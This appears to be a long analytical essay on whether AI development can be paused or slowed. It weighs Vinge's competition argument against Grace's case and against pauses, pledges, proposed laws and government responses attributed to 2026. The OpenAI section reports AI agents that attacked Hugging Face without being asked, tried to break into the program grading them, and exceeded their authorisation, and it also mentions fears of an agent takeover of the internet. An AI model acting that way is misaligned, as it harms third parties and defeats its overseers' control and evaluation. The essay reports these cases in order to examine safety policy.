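Grace complains that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited and to assume that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She calls this a bad mental habit but admits her diagnosis may be unfair.

Delays can be long even for things people badly need. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection kills some 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases suggest that the pressure to develop a useful technology is often weaker than Vinge supposed, and they show how much harm a delay can do.

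Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubted that a delay would save anyone. In a passage that Grace quotes, he predicted that five more actors would be able to destroy the world with AI within two years of the first. If the powerful actors all held back, they would only postpone the deadline for making AI safe, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely.

But a later deadline is valuable if researchers use the time. Suppose making AI safe will take between 0 and 30 years, with every length equally likely. Each year of delay within that range then raises the chance of finishing in time by about 3 percentage points. Grace adds that relations between countries change often, and that public opinion can change very fast, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. A one-year delay might therefore be long enough to win agreement for several more years.

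### The case against delay

About 60 million people die every year, a little over 0.7 percent of the world's population. If safe superhuman AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would let about that many people die. For someone who counts only people alive today and thinks the AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to about 9.3 percent or less. A ten-year delay would have to lower it to about 3 percent, and a delay of more than about fourteen years would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk entirely.

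People who also count future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* counters that AI systems that replaced humanity could build their own civilisation and spread through space, so human extinction would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but not an astronomical loss. Anyone who accepts this has to judge a delay mainly by its effects on living people. The argument depends on whether a machine civilisation would be worth having, which is at least as uncertain as the risk of extinction.

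AI might also reduce other dangers. Grace quotes Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2015 that if the world survives the arrival of advanced AI, an earlier arrival means less time exposed to other catastrophes. Beckstead's argument is a case of differential development in which AI is the protective technology.

Another objection is that careful developers are the most likely to stop. Suppose a leader's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing disaster, a careless rival's has a 40 percent chance, and the rival has a 10 percent chance of finishing first. The total risk is 22 percent. If a pause lets the leader cut its own risk to 15 percent but doubles the rival's chance of finishing first, the total falls to 20 percent. If it triples that chance, the total rises to 22.5 percent. A pause can therefore reduce the total risk even if it makes the careless rival more likely to finish first, as long as it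 doesn't raise that chance too much.

A pause may also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose governments forbid larger training runs but let companies keep buying chips, and the number of chips available for the largest run doubles every year. When the pause ends after three years, the next run could be eight times as large as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would first have done runs two and four times as large, and could have looked for problems at each size.

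Such a pause delays some systems much more than others. A system that developers would have built one year into the pause arrives about two years late. One they would have built five years after the pause began may hardly be late, because they could have caught up by then.

The jump would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips because they could not use them, or if engineers needed lessons from medium-sized systems before they could build large ones. Governments could also make it smaller by raising the limit in stages, or by restricting chips and research as well as training, as the MIRI treaty would.

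Grace lists other arguments for speed. One is that steady progress makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead of the others. Another is that people make better decisions when they have seen what AI can do. She thinks these arguments could support either speed or delay.

### A lead as a budget for pausing

A developer that pauses alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. A six-week pause would use about a third of that lead. Three such pauses would use it up, unless the leader pulled ahead again in between.

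The four-month gap may be an underestimate. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better, and the gap grows to six months if the open model must score higher. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, and companies don't always release their most capable systems. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for the best open model it had tested.

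A single company usually has much less time than this, because its closest rivals also sell closed models. At the end of April 2026, the best systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about 159, 157 and 156 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, and the margins of error overlapped. If all American companies paused, the nearest rivals would probably be Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A joint pause would therefore give each company far more time than it could safely take alone.

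A pause has a different effect if the follower depends on the leader. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, argues that distillation shortens the most expensive part of catching up, and that every Western advance gives Chinese laboratories a new model to distill. A leader that pauses stops producing new models, but the follower can keep distilling the existing ones until it catches up with them.

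The table shows the lead in months after pauses of different lengths, given an initial lead of four months. It assumes that a follower with nothing better to copy moves at half its usual speed. Negative numbers mean that the follower is ahead.

| Follower | After 6 weeks | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops independently | 2.6 | 0 | −8 |
| Copies until it catches up | 2.6 | 0 | −4 |
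| Loses access to the leader's models at once | 3.3 | 2 | −2 |
| Pauses too | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Half speed is a guess, and the true speed could be lower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower with so little compute might struggle to go beyond the leader by itself. But cutting the follower off completely would be difficult, and Sequoia Capital expects state-backed distillation to continue whatever companies do.

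A leader must also decide when to pause. Grace notes that if safety research works better on more advanced systems, a developer with a limited "slowing budget" might do best to save it for later. This assumes that the developer will recognise the right moment. If the last step took researchers by surprise, as in Vinge's scenario, they would take it without having used any of the budget they had saved.

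### Restraint that survives Vinge's argument

If a single company or country permanently gives up a technology that others can develop independently, it delays the technology only by about the length of its lead. A developer that pauses for less time than its lead can still be first, though even this is risky for a company whose rivals are a few weeks behind.

Giving up a technology unilaterally makes more sense when rivals would otherwise copy it, as Joy argued about biological weapons. If the rivals cannot easily invent it themselves, the leader's restraint may delay them for much longer than its original lead.

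When every capable developer pauses, the leader's head start over its rivals no longer limits how long the pause can last. It can last until a developer outside it catches up or a participant cheats undetected. The parties also have to deal with the chips and methods that accumulate during the pause, or developers will make up much of the lost time when it ends.

A partial ban can work well if each violation does little harm, or if people have a safer way to get most of what they want. The ban on editing embryos meets both conditions. A ban on one route to superhuman intelligence would meet neither if the remaining routes were just as dangerous, since one success by any route could be enough to cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

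Vinge's objection applies least to speeding up protection, because that policy doesn't require rivals to hold back. A country that develops a vaccine early has it whatever other countries do. Vinge thought people could still choose the initial conditions, and these include the defences that exist when a technology arrives. But protection against superhuman intelligence would have to work against something cleverer than the people who designed the protection, and Vinge did not believe that confinement or rules would work.

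## Attempts to slow the development of AI

Vinge's prediction was about automation, and AI is now the most important case of automation. Since 2023, scientists, companies and governments have tried to slow its development, though few have tried to stop it. Their attempts provide some evidence on whether the fear of falling behind outweighs the fear of the technology, and whether a developer that holds back merely lets a rival go first.

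### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months before training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to include every important developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Thousands of people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

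No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. In July Musk, who had publicly called for the pause, announced an AI company of his own, xAI. This fits Vinge's argument well, since Musk became another competitor when the others didn't stop. But the letter tested only part of the argument. Since no developer held back, it is still unknown whether a rival would have overtaken one that did.

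In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known how to use the time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei has an interest in this view, since Anthropic was one of the companies the signatories wanted to stop, but he has a point about timing. A six-month pause in 2023 would probably also have delayed the models that safety researchers now learn from, giving researchers no extra time with those models before dangerous ones arrived. Legislators, however, could have used the six months regardless of the state of the models.

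### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This event probably fits Vinge's prediction better than any other in these years. A company that considered the technology dangerous weakened its own rule because others might not follow it. If every company adopted the new rule, at most one would have to pause, and none would if the race were close.

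Yet in the same month Anthropic began to hold back a model called Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back until June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months. This delayed the release but not necessarily research, since a company can train its next model while withholding the last one from customers. Still, Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage that, given Vinge's first premise, one would expect it to use.

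In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. It wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause development. Scientific American reports that Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for this, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and said the leading laboratories would have to take part.

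In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) found it hard to take the proposal seriously. He wrote that a pause would be convenient for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue while its competitors stood still. Tech Trenches objected that a company that promises to slow down only if all its rivals do will never have to keep its promise, because at least one will refuse.

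That objection is right if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, a conditional promise may be what each side needs, as long as each can check that the others are keeping theirs. But such a promise doesn't require Anthropic to give anything up until the others accept it, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was willing to.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses had a more immediate cause. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei described the agents as behaving like a fanatically devoted collective. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to break into the program grading them.

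In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its newest models for release. In September, after further incidents, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said this second pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

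According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

It is hard to say how much delay all this caused. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, guessed that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about six weeks in the autumn. Meanwhile its main rival, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. To that extent, Vinge was right that when one company holds back, its competitors go ahead.

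He was less right about why companies hold back. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had misbehaved, and a company whose agents attack strangers may face lawsuits and new laws, whatever its rivals do. A model that does not follow instructions is also a poor product, so competition can favour some caution. But such caution lasts only until the company believes it has fixed the fault, and it does not protect against a dangerous machine that passes every test.

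Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise the researchers who took it, but the events of 2026 suggest that earlier steps can give a warning. Von Neumann could imagine people accepting a ban on invention only after disasters. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, and it led to pauses of a few weeks.

### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, linking his proposal to a staff letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

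Amodei didn't propose to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he hoped that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three measures:

- Every leading company would admit independent evaluators and give them much the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
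- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first of these immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei noted that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination because of legal obstacles. Competition law, for example, generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. It may therefore prevent AI companies from agreeing to hold back, even though Vinge thought laws could not restrain companies.

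OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. This would do little about Amodei's main worry, because companies use AI to help build its successors before they release it to customers.

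Altman's promise is the clearest example of reciprocity between the companies. He made it in less than a day, but keeping it has been harder. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access promised. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control.

Amodei thinks competition can also push companies toward caution. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he claims that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Since companies compete for engineers, this might explain why a letter from staff could succeed where the 2023 letter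 failed. Mowshowitz likes the idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same, and that its best practices are still far from good enough.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress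 by January.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities work to safety, security and related tasks, and was moving more than 100 others, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. These transfers could matter more than the delay if they outlast it. Smaller research projects continued, however, and Amodei admitted that they would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

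Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay goes against the reasoning behind the February policy, since he was describing a close race rather than a comfortable lead.

Six weeks is a short delay, however, given the speed of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks every year and otherwise kept up the doubled speed, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46/52). It would take almost nine such delays to gain one of the extra years Amodei hoped for in September.

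Outsiders also cannot easily check that the delay is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. One commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose such a public deception. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the prospectus it filed in October for its share sale already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risks.

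Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but this does not necessarily mean that investors think caution costs nothing. They could have read about the delay in October, and index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining the index they track.

People disagree about the motive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that would suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers such charges by arguing that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public. *Fear of losing control*, a Bulgarian news report (*Страх от загуба на контрол*), connects the essay with the Democrats' coming control of Congress in January 2027. The motive affects how long the restraint will last. A company that fears its next model may delay again when the models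 become more dangerous, while one that wants to influence a law may lose interest once Congress has voted.

The commenter who estimated OpenAI's delay thinks Anthropic's conduct is rational on its own assumptions. Suppose its leaders believe that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if somebody else does. They would want everyone to slow down but would refuse to stop alone. This is Tan's saviour premium, and it supports Vinge's argument. By early December the delay had not ended, so it was too soon to know whether Anthropic had lost its position because of it or whether anyone would copy it.

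### Whether competition is the real obstacle to a pause

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons, only the first of which is about competition: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't make clear whether he is rejecting a pause by American companies alone or one that includes China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everybody joined it, and suspects his answer is no. If so, Vinge's conclusion might be right for a reason Vinge did not give. The leading developers would be going ahead because they want what the technology offers, so a treaty that removed the rivalry would not be enough to stop them.

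Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe AI could be safe. Unlike the February policy, this promise doesn't depend on the size of Anthropic's lead. If the company kept it, at least one developer would behave quite differently from the governments in Vinge's sentence about deadly fear. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes safety is achievable or expects to notice in time if it isn't.

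Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar thinks slowing development is not enough. Vinge's argument applies most strongly to a law like this, because it would bind only the country with the leading companies.

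### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei wants Congress to pass a weaker law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally, or selling it. They would have to accept outside tests and embedded evaluators, and the authorities could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Safety standards would rise with a model's capability. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules.

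His most unusual proposal is a waiting period. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day version, during which it may use the new model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable.

How much this slows a company depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose developing the next model takes 120 days with the old model's help, and the work goes *s* times as fast with the new model. If the company has to wait *W* days before using the new model, it works at the old speed until then and at the new speed afterwards, so it needs *W* + (120 − *W*)/*s* days. The table gives the number of days between one model and the next.

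| How much faster the new model makes the work | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80 | 85 | 100 | 110 |
| 3 times | 40 | 49 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 times | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

The wait slows development only slightly when the new model helps a little, but it determines almost the whole pace when the model helps enormously. People then have time to study each model before it contributes to its successor. The rule therefore restrains self-improvement most when it would otherwise be fastest, which is what Amodei wants. He compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

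A company would hesitate to adopt the 90-day wait alone. On the same figures, with a threefold speed-up, it would need 100 days for each new model, while a rival that didn't wait would need 40. A voluntary wait of 14 days would add only about nine days. Amodei accepts that only a law can ensure wide compliance. An American law could remove a company's disadvantage against American rivals but not foreign ones.

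Enforcing the wait would also require separating safety research from capabilities research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research during its 14 days. An outside evaluator could decide more impartially but would still face von Neumann's difficulty, since someone who studies why a model makes mistakes may also learn how to make the next one more capable.

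### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman says the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people's own abilities grow. At each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further, beginning with humans' ability to monitor what the model is doing.

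OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of one in ten (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means better prediction. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so they could stop when a model reached the limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is, so OpenAI would use other tests as well.

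UA.News points out that the statement does not specify a role for governments or a penalty for companies that break the rules. This makes it closer to a voluntary request than a ban for now.

It does describe the companies' problem clearly. OpenAI says it is making major decisions about safety without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. A company that means this would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same, as in the middle range of Grace's game.

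OpenAI's plans are a reason for doubt. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed the company's main goals for the next period, which included building an automated AI researcher, using it to work on alignment, and keeping people involved in the process of self-improvement. OpenAI was asking for common limits on a race while continuing to develop the technology most likely to speed it up. Vinge would not have been surprised, but a company in a coordination game might also do this as long as it expected the others to keep going.

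### Whether American restraint would let China go first

Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

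ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing down would endanger the American lead less than people suppose. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, because they distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets.

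If American companies delayed each new model's release by another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between them might not change much. If American companies gave up some of their computing power instead, ChinaTalk expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took.

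This second estimate leaves little margin. If companies' compute grows fourfold each year, halving a company's compute sets it back about six months. That delay would use up almost all of the present American lead, unless Chinese progress also slowed for lack of American models to follow. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and he doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself.

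Vinge's argument assumes that the "someone else" is a rival who can develop the technology alone. If ChinaTalk is right, China cannot yet advance at its present speed on its own, so American restraint would delay both countries. The delays of 2026 were too short to test this.

### What governments have agreed to

Governments have been less willing to slow down than the companies they might regulate. According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". This is very close to Vinge's reason, but it doesn't confirm his stronger claim that governments would go on even in deadly fear, because Trump has shown no sign of such fear.

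The Chinese reaction was hostile too. Romero quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. The complaint is understandable, since Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips while both sides slowed down, in effect asking China to stay behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is behind often prefers to race even when the leader would rather pause.

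The United States has also refused what it calls "globalist regulation" of AI. Its main domestic measure in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and none of the companies gave up a model or agreed to develop one more slowly. If the auditors get real access, the accord could help companies trust one another later, which would matter more than its current requirements.

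In the same month the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to continue talking. The agreement doesn't require either government to slow down, and each can choose what it reports. The hotline could still help both sides learn how dangerous the technology is, and in several of the game-theoretic models restraint is more likely when both sides share a higher estimate of the danger. By December it was still unclear whether the talks would lead to restraint.

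After the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a limit on how far weapons may act without a human decision, and also said, "We must stay ahead." A country can reserve decisions about force for people and still try to build the most capable AI in the world. Governments may therefore find such a limit much easier to accept than slower development. If they kept to it, the limit would change how they use AI without delaying more capable systems.
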